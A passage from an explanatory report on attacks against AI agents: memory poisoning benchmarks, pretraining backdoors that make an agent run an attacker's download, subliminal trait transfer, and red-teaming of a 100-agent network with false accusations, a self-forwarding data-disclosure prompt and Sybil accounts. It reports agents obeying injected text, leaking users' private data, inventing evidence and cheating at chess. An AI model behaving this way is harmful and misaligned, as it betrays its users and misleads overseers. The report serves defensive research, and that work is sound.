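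A-MEM and Graphiti stored the poison about equally often, and the agent acted on it about equally often once a search returned it. Nearly all the difference between the two systems comes from retrieval, so inspecting only the stored memory would not reveal it. A-MEM saves each session as a note and links it to related notes. A search returns whole notes and their linked neighbours, which can include much of the original text. Graphiti also keeps a record of the session, but a search returns only the short facts it has extracted about how people and things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the poison word for word, but none of the facts it returned contained it.

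Mem0 loses much of the poison earlier, when it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and saves only those. In about four in ten sequences, no trace of the poison remained. When Mem0 returned the poison, the agent acted on it less often than with the other systems, possibly because the extracted fact kept less of the original instruction.

Letta's memory has a core section that the agent receives at every task, in addition to search results. The poison affected only 16.7% of sequences with Letta, compared with 45.7% with A-MEM, but the shares of affected tasks were much closer (15.3% and 21.0%). This suggests that the poison seldom affected a sequence in Letta, but when it did, it influenced most of the tasks that followed. An entry in the core section would have that effect, because it doesn't have to match the search for each new task.

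### Persistence and propagation

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways that poison can return from memory. In persistence, the memory system retrieves an entry that it saved or changed in the session where the agent first read the poison. In propagation, it retrieves a poisoned entry that it created or rewrote in a later session.

With the basic attack, 60% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals contained only original entries, 8% contained only later ones and 32% contained both. For Graphiti, the shares were 82%, 5% and 13%. Most of the influence therefore came from the original entries, but all five systems also produced new ones.

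The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each task, so the systems could not simply copy old entries into new ones. New poisoned entries came mainly from the agent's own behaviour. If a planted rule leads the agent to transfer money, for example, the memory system may save a record of the transfer. In a later session, that record looks like evidence that such transfers are normal. Some systems also rewrite existing entries when new material arrives, which can poison a previously harmless entry.

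Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries together can make an instruction look like an established practice, making the agent more likely to follow it. The results of their stronger attacks fit this idea, since the share of poisoned retrievals that included later entries rose by 15 to 31 percentage points and the agent acted on the poison more often. But an agent that follows the instruction more often also leaves more records of doing so, so the spread of poisoned entries may be partly a result of the attack's success.

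### Stronger attacks and fuller memories

The next table gives the share of later tasks affected under four conditions. The two right-hand columns cover 31 sequences that mix all four kinds of work.

| Memory system | One kind of work, basic attack | One kind of work, stronger attack | Mixed work, no earlier history | Mixed work, long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
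| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

The stronger attacks affected more of the later tasks in every system, but in some systems they had less effect in the poisoned session. With Graphiti, the agent carried out the attacker's goal during that session in 23% of runs under the basic attack and 4% under the stronger one. With Mem0, the figure fell from 21% to 10%, while the effect on later tasks more than doubled. A security test that ended with the first session would have made the stronger attacks look weaker than the basic ones in both systems.

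Results also varied between models. Yang and colleagues tried the stronger attacks on three other models without adapting the attacks to them. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the poison in every later task, but the attack affected only 15% of those tasks. With Memora, 49% of later tasks were affected when the model was GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 30% when it was GPT-5.6-Luna. Graphiti had the lowest rate of affected tasks with all four models.

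For the long-history test, the researchers first filled each memory with an average of 48 harmless conversations, or about 500 messages. The systems still stored the poison about as often as before, but each search then covered many more entries. A-MEM retrieved the poison in 38% of later tasks, down from 70%. Letta retrieved it in 8%, down from 56%, and the agent acted on it in none of those tasks. The researchers think the existing memories influenced what Letta moved into its core section, and that this usually kept the poison out.

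An attack with a lower success rate per task can still affect many users. With the long history, Memora's agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of sequences.

Poison also tended to have less effect when it arrived halfway through a sequence. Letta's rate under the stronger attack dropped from 46% to 7%, although Mem0's rose slightly, from 21% to 25%. A new agent with little in its memory may therefore be the easiest target. But the researchers developed these attacks against agents that started with empty memories, and an attack designed for a fuller memory might lose less of its effect.

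MemSecBench reports a higher attack success rate than MemoryDojo. It ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The poisoned entry remained in memory in 84.2% of cases, and the attack caused the intended harm in 50.3%. The rate is probably higher mainly because Chen and colleagues wrote each later task to give the agent a natural reason to use the poisoned entry, whereas most tasks in MemoryDojo had no special connection with it. The 50.3% is therefore closer to the risk on a day when a relevant invoice arrives than on an average day.

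### From one agent to the next

MemoryDojo follows a single agent over time. If several agents share a memory, a poisoned entry can also spread between them. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes how one agent's entry can move into shared memory, where another agent retrieves it in a later round. Checking messages between agents would not catch this entry, because it can spread without the two agents messaging each other.

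Wang measured how far false or manipulative content travels in a chain of four agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, each with its own instructions and context window. Wang planted the content only in the planner, so later agents could receive it only through messages, tool results or shared records. The experiment did not distinguish between these routes. It had 300 runs, 100 for each condition.

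| | No checks | Comparison with known good outputs | Detection of unusual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output contaminated | 75% | 0% | 4% |
| At least one agent contaminated | 78% | 60% | 60% |
| All four agents contaminated | 39% | 0% | 0% |

Without checks, the planner's output showed contamination in 40 runs, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75. In at least 35 runs, the final output was contaminated although the planner's output had looked clean. Perhaps some planted content affects only certain kinds of work. For example, a preference for one programming language might not change a plan, but it would show once a later agent had to recommend a language. If so, a check on the planner alone would miss such content.

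The rise contrasts with Singh and Pawar's report chain, where fewer of the altered numbers remained at each step. A writer can drop a number to save space, but a preference can influence any sentence a later agent writes.

The checks at every boundary between agents kept the final output clean or nearly so, but contamination still reached some agents, and in some runs more than one, before a check stopped it. The perfect result depended on reference outputs that Wang had produced before planting the content. As with Singh and Pawar's gates, a working system would rarely have these, and Wang calls the result an upper bound.

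A more practical check is to have a model examine the answer in a separate call, without the contaminated context. In tests of eight models outside the chain, this reduced contamination by 20 to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. Asking a model to check itself within the same context was less reliable. It had no effect on GPT-4o mini, and with Claude Sonnet 4, contamination rose from 14 of 20 runs to 16, which could be chance.

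Summaries can hide contamination from toxicity filters. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, simulated 200 pairs of online discussions in which the first agent was either hostile or neutral. Later agents read a running summary and the message they were answering. A standard toxicity filter rated every summary as safe, yet replies written with these summaries had an average toxicity score (from 0 to 1) of 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a neutral one. A summary could omit the insults but still describe the discussion as a fight.

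In tests with GPT-4o mini, rewriting summaries that failed the filter left more than half of this gap, which is unsurprising given that all of them had passed. Cleaning each message before the summary was written removed almost all of it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only about a tenth as large to begin with, and rewriting the summaries closed most of it. The study measured hostility, not false facts, so it shows only that a summary can carry an influence that a filter doesn't recognise.

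### Deleting an entry and its copies

Deleting the original poisoned entry is not enough once the poison has spread to later entries. In MemoryDojo, 40% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals under the basic attack and 63% under the stronger attack included at least one later entry. Deleting only the originals after the last task would have left those later entries in place.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested deletion in *AfterDeleteBench*, using invented secrets instead of poison. They gave an agent a secret, let the memory system build a summary, and then deleted the original record. Qwen2.5-7B still revealed the secret in about two thirds of 400 cases, and never did so in matching cases where it had not received one. This is unsurprising, since the summary repeated the records word for word, but it shows that a deletion command can succeed while a full copy remains.

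The researchers then removed every complete copy of the secret but left its parts in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three small models reconstructed it in 62 to 99% of cases. False figures can survive similarly. If an agent's memory contained the Boeing report, a search for $71.2 billion would not find an entry that mentioned only the 8.3% rise or the supply chain problems.

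The successful method relied on provenance data, in which the memory system had recorded the entries each summary came from. Saleh and colleagues used this data to remove every summary that depended on the deleted record and rebuild it from the remaining entries. The models then recovered none of the secrets. But the benchmark was designed to record every dependency. In practice, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes, a clean-up can only cover the affected entries that someone has found.

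The clean-up also has to stop the agent from saving the deleted information again. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B had recovered 76 deleted secrets. It repeated 64 of them in a new session when it could not write to memory, and all 76 when it could. A filter that blocked new copies of the secrets prevented this increase but did not affect the copies already in memory.

Agents that repair their own memories can also delete entries they need. MemSecBench tested whether agents could do this repair without being told which entry was wrong. They removed or neutralised the false entry in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but in only 56.1% did they also keep all the harmless memories that later work required. The software running the agent affected the results as much as the memory system did. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, repair fully succeeded in 93% of cases in the agent program OpenClaw, but in only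 24% in Hermes. Repair might succeed more often than in either program if a user can name the false entry.

*memorywire* (2026) compared seven automatic methods on a store with 30 poisoned entries. It scored each method as

score = H(removed, kept) × resistance

where H is the harmonic mean of the share of poison removed and the share of useful memory kept, and resistance measures how well the store avoids the poison's return. Doing nothing scores zero, and so does erasing everything. Deleting all entries from untrusted sources did best, with 0.64. Scanning the text for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the scanner looked for signs of prompt injection and leaked passwords, while the poison consisted of plausible claims.

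Deleting false entries by source works only if each entry still names its true source. If an agent reads a stranger's email and saves its content as a user preference, the record may name only the agent as the source. The hardest entries in the test contained a false instruction inside a genuine memory from a trusted source. No automatic method removed the instruction without also deleting the genuine information, so the memorywire tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

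*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 27 provide a way to return memory to an earlier state. None describe how to carry a deletion through to dependent entries, search indexes, summaries and later actions, and the survey found no account of how to do this across several agents. Actions are the hardest to correct, since deleting the supplier's outdated bank details does not bring back the payment of 13 July. Someone would have to review everything the agent did while the entry was in its memory.

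## Poisoned training data and models trained on other models' output

Poisoned training data changes the model's parameters. Unlike a false memory entry, which can be hard to trace but exists as text, it leaves no entry that someone can find and delete.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, selected datasets to turn the model into an assistant or an agent. Training an existing model further on a smaller dataset is called fine-tuning. An attacker can get text into the pretraining data by publishing web pages, but post-training data is usually private.

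### Behaviour that needs a trigger

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned examples and shows only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a rare string of characters, an ordinary phrase or a topic, and the poisoned examples link it to the behaviour the attacker wants. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't expose the backdoor. A backdoored analyst agent could calculate correctly for thousands of companies and misreport the figures for only one.

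### The 250-document study

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic number of documents for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

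The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training data.

The backdoor was harmless and only made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers scored how much less predictable the text became, and counted a rise of 50 as clear damage. With 250 documents, the score rose by more than 200 at all four model sizes, while with 100 the attack did not work reliably at any size. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

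According to a chart that Anthropic published, 250 documents affected the smallest model least, so extra clean text did not protect the larger models. But 250 is not a general minimum, because the researchers tried only three quantities and another backdoor might need more or fewer documents.

Souly and colleagues also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both settings, the attacks' success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. For Llama, this held even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

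The study does not show whether the pattern holds for much larger models or more serious behaviour. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to install backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety training. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a pretraining backdoor survives realistic post-training. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

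An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this harder than writing 250 of them, since an attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer. It may still be feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

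### A backdoor that survived post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more serious backdoor and followed it through post-training. They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website when the trigger was present.

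One trigger was text that would occur naturally on a particular company's computers. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table shows the share of prompts for which the finished agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
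| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Post-training did not remove the backdoor. Given the ordinary trigger, the largest model produced the command 92.0% of the time after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% of the time after the last. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and the poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard ability tests.

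The rate for a single attempt is lower than the table suggests. If every attempt had the same chance p of producing the command, then

1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927

and p would be 7.9%. The average would be higher if some prompts triggered the backdoor more easily than others. Hu and colleagues chose the 32-attempt measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

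Larger models were more vulnerable, but this does not directly test the finding of Souly and colleagues. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models had no extra clean data to dilute the poison. The experiment also used far more poison, about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string.

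Those 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents of the earlier study. Similar amounts of poisoned text therefore had a strong effect when the goal was gibberish but a weak one when the goal was a harmful command. This suggests more serious behaviour takes more poisoned text to produce, though the two studies differed in many other ways. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not test such small amounts with the ordinary trigger, which was more effective.

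Filtering the training data may not be a reliable defence. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document, and the kind that is harder to filter was also much more effective (92.7% compared with 3.2% for the largest model and the ordinary trigger). They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. Such checks could stop an unexpected download but would not help if the backdoor made an agent report a false sales figure.

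### Poison in model-written training data

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. If the model that writes the data has a backdoor, a model trained on that data might acquire the backdoor too. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this by poisoning 2% of the examples used to fine-tune Llama 3 8B, having the model answer ordinary questions, and checking the answers for the planted content.

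Ordinary poison rarely appeared in the answers. Liang and colleagues write that the rate stayed below 0.1%, but their detailed results show rates up to 0.45% for backdoors and 1.1% for a planted false fact. The share of poison in the answers was still usually below the 2% in the original training data.

Liang and colleagues argue that whether poison spreads from one model to another through synthetic data depends on the questions developers use to generate that data. A model poisoned to praise one politician will seldom show it if few questions mention politics. In three public datasets totaling about 4.3 million questions, at most 0.24% of the questions in any one dataset concerned a poisoned topic. Because the attacker doesn't control which questions the developer asks, they conclude that even poisoning 40% of the first model's training data would not make the poison spread.

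The 40% figure is an inference from these counts, and it assumes that the model's answers to unrelated questions stay clean however heavily an attacker poisons the model. The false-fact result raises some doubt about this assumption. A wrong value for the mathematical constant e appeared in 1.1% of answers, although almost none of the questions in the dataset concerned e. The constant may have come up while the model was solving problems that didn't mention it.

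Liang and colleagues then designed an attack to overcome this barrier by teaching the model to include the planted text in answers on unrelated subjects. The table shows the range of results across five types of backdoor, again with 2% of the training data poisoned.

| Intended behaviour | Ordinary poison: first model shows it when triggered | Ordinary poison: synthetic data containing it | Purpose-built attack: first model shows it when triggered | Purpose-built attack: synthetic data containing it |
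|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying harmful requests | 85–90% | 0–0.12% | 86–93% | 22–67% |
| Negative replies | 25–100% | 0–0.45% | 19–64% | 53–66% |
| Refusing requests | 54–100% | 0–0.40% | 28–58% | 26–64% |

The purpose-built attack spread far more widely but usually made the backdoor less effective in the first model, except for harmful requests. Combining both kinds of poison avoided most of this loss. The researchers also trained a series of models, each on the previous model's output. Attack success fell sharply after the first model with ordinary poison but stayed stable over five generations with the purpose-built attack.

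These infection rates include any output that contains the planted text, even if the output contradicts it. In one example, the model gave the false value of e and then pointed out that it was the value of pi. Some planted sentences were plainly out of place, such as an opinion about a politician in a letter to an estate agent. A developer who checked whether answers were relevant might remove many of these sentences. An automatic detector based on sudden changes in the text's predictability caught 87% of poisoned examples when the planted text was in a random position, but only 29% when the researchers had disguised it. It also wrongly flagged 14% of clean examples. In most tests, disguised text appeared in less of the synthetic data than undisguised text did.

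### Traits passed on through numbers

A student model can also pick up a trait from data that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love an animal, such as the owl, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student, which started as the same model without the instruction, became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

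The transfer of a trait from teacher to student seems to depend on arbitrary features of the parameters they share, not on any meaning in the numbers the student is trained on. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added the same random noise to the parameters of both models. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the trait. Dependence on shared parameters would also explain why teacher and student normally have to start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when they started from different models, although some later experiments found a weak effect.

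Most early experiments used harmless preferences, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor. The teacher models answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with female names, and in English for prompts without them. Students trained only on number sequences from the teachers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names or no names.

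In another test, the teacher model cheated in a chess game that it could win only by cheating. Student models trained on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training.

In both tests, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone. A developer running its own teacher has these probabilities, but someone collecting a model's text from the web does not. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the numbers, the backdoor needed 50 times as much data and peaked at 17.0%. They present their results as proof that this transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in commercial training.

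The result also limits what the synthetic-data experiments can show about safety. Liang and colleagues measured spread mainly by searching the first model's answers for planted content. That kind of search would have missed the French backdoor, which passed to the student models through data that contained neither names nor French.

### The dispute over how robust the effect is

Several studies in 2026 found that subliminal learning was weak or absent in many models. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tested animal preferences in four models and found clear transfer only in Qwen2.5-7B. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found it much weaker in Gemma than in Qwen and essentially absent in Ministral.

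*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argued that subliminal learning results from one fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the model's parameters.

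Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed. One student that had learned from a teacher that favored wolves named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none. This could limit the spread of such traits in a chain, where each agent usually has its own instructions.

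Later results contradict the claim that the effect depends on LoRA. Morgulis and Hewitt created the teacher's bias by altering its internal activity instead of instructing it, and found that the effect survived full fine-tuning in all four of their models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that the effect also survived full fine-tuning when the teacher was given ordinary instructions, provided there was enough data.

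Feng and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. With 25,800 examples, the student named cats in 87% of answers at the lowest LoRA rank and in 3% after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 examples, the preference also transferred strongly under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new examples. They also found that the peak in transfer at intermediate ranks came from using one learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training update) for every rank. When they chose the best rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks.

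Differences in training may also explain why studies of the same model conflict. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe reported preferences of almost 100% in the 8-billion-parameter version. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 examples per animal instead of 10,000 and searched for suitable training settings for each model.

Some traits also transfer better than others. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a model's preference for an animal transferred best if researchers could also produce it by pushing the model's internal activity in a single direction. For some animals, neither this method nor training on another model's output produced the preference.

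Subliminal learning appears to be real but sensitive to the model, the trait and the training method. Feng and colleagues note that the same data can have little effect in one training run and a strong effect in another. A developer who finds no transfer in a small trial cannot assume that the data is safe for a larger one.

### One model behind several agents

Corruption in a running chain can cause harm within minutes, whereas corrupted training data has no effect until someone uses a model trained on it. The chain's logs may record the resulting error, but they don't contain the training examples that caused it.

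Subliminal learning also doesn't happen when one agent only reads another's output, because reading text doesn't change the model's parameters. Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences in models' prompts, and this did not reveal the teacher's trait. The numbers could still pass on a trait later if a developer trained a new model on the chain's saved output.

Agents built on the same model share any backdoor it has and any false information it learned in training. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists this shared backdoor as a threat, along with backdoors in a model that several agents use to search their documents.

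In Wang and Mannby's experiments, forged records caused almost no errors when the orchestrator and sub-agent were the same strong model, but that arrangement also gives both agents any backdoor the model has. A reviewing model from another developer would be less likely to have the same backdoor. But both developers may have collected the same poisoned web pages, and if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, a larger dataset would not protect either developer.

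When agents share a backdoor, each one acts on it only if the trigger appears in its input. A researcher agent that summarises a document may leave out a rare string, but an ordinary trigger, such as a company's name, is much more likely to reach the reviewer.

### Triggers in another agent's message

Some experiments come close to testing whether another agent's message can trigger a backdoor. Hu and colleagues put their rare string in material the agent had to read, such as a chat message, a support ticket or part of a log, and it worked for 10.5% of prompts. Another agent's message could contain the same string, but the test did not include a second agent.

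*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) used the multi-agent setting as a backdoor trigger. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when it appeared to be working alone and vulnerable code when the prompt indicated that other agents would use its output. A safety test of the model alone could therefore miss the problem. The researchers described the other agents in the prompt but did not run them. They used control prompts to check whether the model was responding to the setting or only to words associated with it.

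*BackdoorAgent* (2026) provides a way to follow a trigger through an agent's plans, memory and tool results, each of which can carry it into the agent's next step. *Collaborative Shadows* (2025) studies backdoors distributed across several collaborating agents, and describes the weaknesses that such collaboration creates as largely unexplored. It is unknown how often the trigger for the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted would survive if one agent read it and passed on only a summary.

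## False claims among agents that answer one another

Hsu and colleagues found that a slanted opinion can weaken as it passes from agent to agent in a one-way chain. But many systems let agents answer one another over several rounds, so an agent's output can come back to it as input. If the analyst rewords the researcher's $36 million figure and sends it back, the researcher may mistake it for a second source, although nobody has looked at the filing again.

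### An accusation with 299 comments

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes researchers' attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent worked for a particular person and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated it every few minutes. The agents posted in a forum, sent direct messages, traded goods and voted on one another's posts, and those with low scores lost access to some tools. The agents had weeks of shared history by the time of the tests.

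In one test, the attacker manipulated an agent into posting that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few other agents to upvote and comment on the post. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents invented supporting evidence, such as attempts by the accused agent to find out what it could access. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. The person whose agent made the accusation had neither written nor approved it, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker.

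Comments and votes made the post more visible. This brought in more agents, whose comments looked like further evidence. An agent that arrived late would have found many others that seemed to have witnessed an event that never happened.

The comment count makes it look as if more agents took part than did, because the agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of the comments. The other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. Microsoft Research doesn't report how many of the 42 agents the attacker had nudged, how many supported the accusation, or how many comments an ordinary post received. The test shows that a false claim can set off such a reaction, but not how often that would happen.

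### A message that forwards itself

In another attack, the attacker sent one agent an instruction instead of a false claim. The instruction was to disclose private data and pass the message on. All six agents in the test group received the message and disclosed data. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered more than 100 model calls, which the platform charged to the agents' users.

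Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so it went round the group without multiplying. The test therefore shows that such a message can persist, but gives little evidence of how fast one could spread through the whole platform.

Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration of self-copying prompts in *Prompt Infection*. They simulated groups of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one compromised agent, the prompt reached every agent in the smallest group after about 5 turns and every agent in the largest after about 11. A version that did not influence what the agents recalled from memory soon died out.

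Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling each message as written by an agent. The label was not enough by itself, but it worked well alongside other defences. It helps a model distinguish another agent's text from a user's request. A false accusation contains no request, so knowing that an agent wrote it doesn't show whether it is true.

### Three accounts with one owner

A cautious agent might ask others to confirm a claim before acting on it. To exploit this, the attacker on Microsoft's platform opened three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account contacted the same agent about an audit that did not exist and named the other two as independent auditors, so an agent that tried to verify the story with them was asking the attacker. Security researchers call the use of several false identities a Sybil attack.

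One agent replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged messages with and a summary of each conversation. Another added text from the attacker to its standing instructions. Others refused, and one said that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research writes that many agents complied and some resisted, but gives no numbers.

Agreement is valuable only if the sources can be wrong separately. Suppose three agents each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 20% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is then wrong in

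3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of cases. If two of the agents merely repeat the third, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and adding more copies doesn't change that. If one attacker writes all three answers, the majority is wrong whenever the attacker wants it to be.

Sometimes there are clues that accounts are connected. One victim received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds, and a timing check might have caught this. But a more patient attacker could spread the messages over days.

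Agents can also hide the origin of a request unintentionally. In another test, the attacker asked one agent to find out about another agent's user. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions, and the second answered with details that included a medical schedule and an emergency contact. The second agent could not tell that the questions began with a stranger, because the attacker never contacted it and the wording was not the attacker's.

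### Warnings spread by the same route

A few agents on the platform became more cautious without specific instructions. One, which had only a general instruction to protect its user's private data, began to post frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed the statement's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

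This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group that had not seen the statement, so something else may have caused the refusals. The caution also spread through popular posts, as the accusation had. The accusation was itself a security warning, so a group that learns caution this way could learn to distrust the wrong agent.

Microsoft Research recommends limits on how far and how fast messages can travel, quarantine for suspected outbreaks, checks that supporting accounts are independent, and records of who told whom. It reports no tests of these proposals, although the existing cap on actions ended the self-forwarding loop. The results come from one internal platform, small groups of affected agents, and models older than the leading ones of December 2026.

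### How a group comes to share one false statement

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test of groups of three or four agents in six software frameworks. LangChain and MetaGPT arranged the agents in a chain, CrewAI and LangGraph connected the workers through a coordinator, and in AutoGen and CAMEL all the agents read a shared conversation. The researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. At each step, they measured the share of agents that repeated the notice or relied on it. They define a false consensus as occurring when that share stays above a set threshold for several rounds.

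In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. Including a reviewer in some groups did not reliably stop the spread. However, the researchers had put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust.

In a separate test, researchers sent agents false claims in ordinary messages. A bare claim seldom reached the final result, except in MetaGPT on mathematical problems (47% of runs). When the researchers made the same kind of claim look more credible, it reached the final result in 77 to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32 to 52% in CrewAI. Whether a claim spread therefore depended largely on how credible it looked. The paper doesn't name the model that ran the agents, so it is unclear how well these rates apply to current agents.

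Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an equation like those for infectious diseases. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the statement by round t, then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The transmission rate β is the chance that an agent that has adopted the statement passes it to a reader in a given round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the agents that agent i reads passes the statement on.

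For five agents that all read one another, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With this β, an agent that reads one adopter has a 37% chance of adopting the statement in that round, and an agent that reads four has an 84% chance (1 − 0.63⁴). The equation counts each repetition as an independent chance of adoption, even if all four adopters got the statement from the same place.

Those values come from a test with a meaningless code word, so they describe copying more than persuasion. The equation also fitted records of real false claims, but less closely, with a mean squared error of 0.029 compared with at most 0.0045 for the code word.

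The equation also gives a condition for a rare statement to start growing:

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here A is a table of which agents read which, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the connections feed outputs back into the group. ρ(A) is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 2 for a coordinator with four workers. It is 0 for a one-way chain, so the condition can never hold there, yet the notice reached most or all agents in both chain frameworks. The condition describes growth through feedback, but a chain can pass a false statement to its last agent without feedback.

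Xie and colleagues also argue that groups resist correction more as time passes. Their evidence is that agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated text before a correction at step 2 and 3.9 before one at step 6. A later correction inevitably leaves more contaminated text to correct, so the increase does not show that the agents become harder to convince.

### Stubborn agents and central positions

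How far a false statement spreads depends heavily on which agent introduces it. Xie and colleagues found that one planted with the coordinator reached all the agents in both CrewAI and LangGraph, while one planted with a worker reached 16% of them in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph.

Abedini and colleagues found the same pattern in groups of six agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer whatever the others wrote. Such an agent only argues through the normal channels, without taking control of the others or changing their instructions, as Abedini explains in idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026). On questions that the group otherwise answered correctly, it turned 65% of the other agents' answers from right to wrong when it was at the centre, compared with 33% when all the agents talked to one another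 and 24% when it was at the edge. These figures are averages across six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

Their explanation uses the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Let ψ be the share of an agent's final opinion that comes from others and not from its own first view. If the stubborn agent is at the centre of a group of N agents, the others hear from nobody else, and its share of the group's average opinion is

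1/N + ψ × (N − 1)/N

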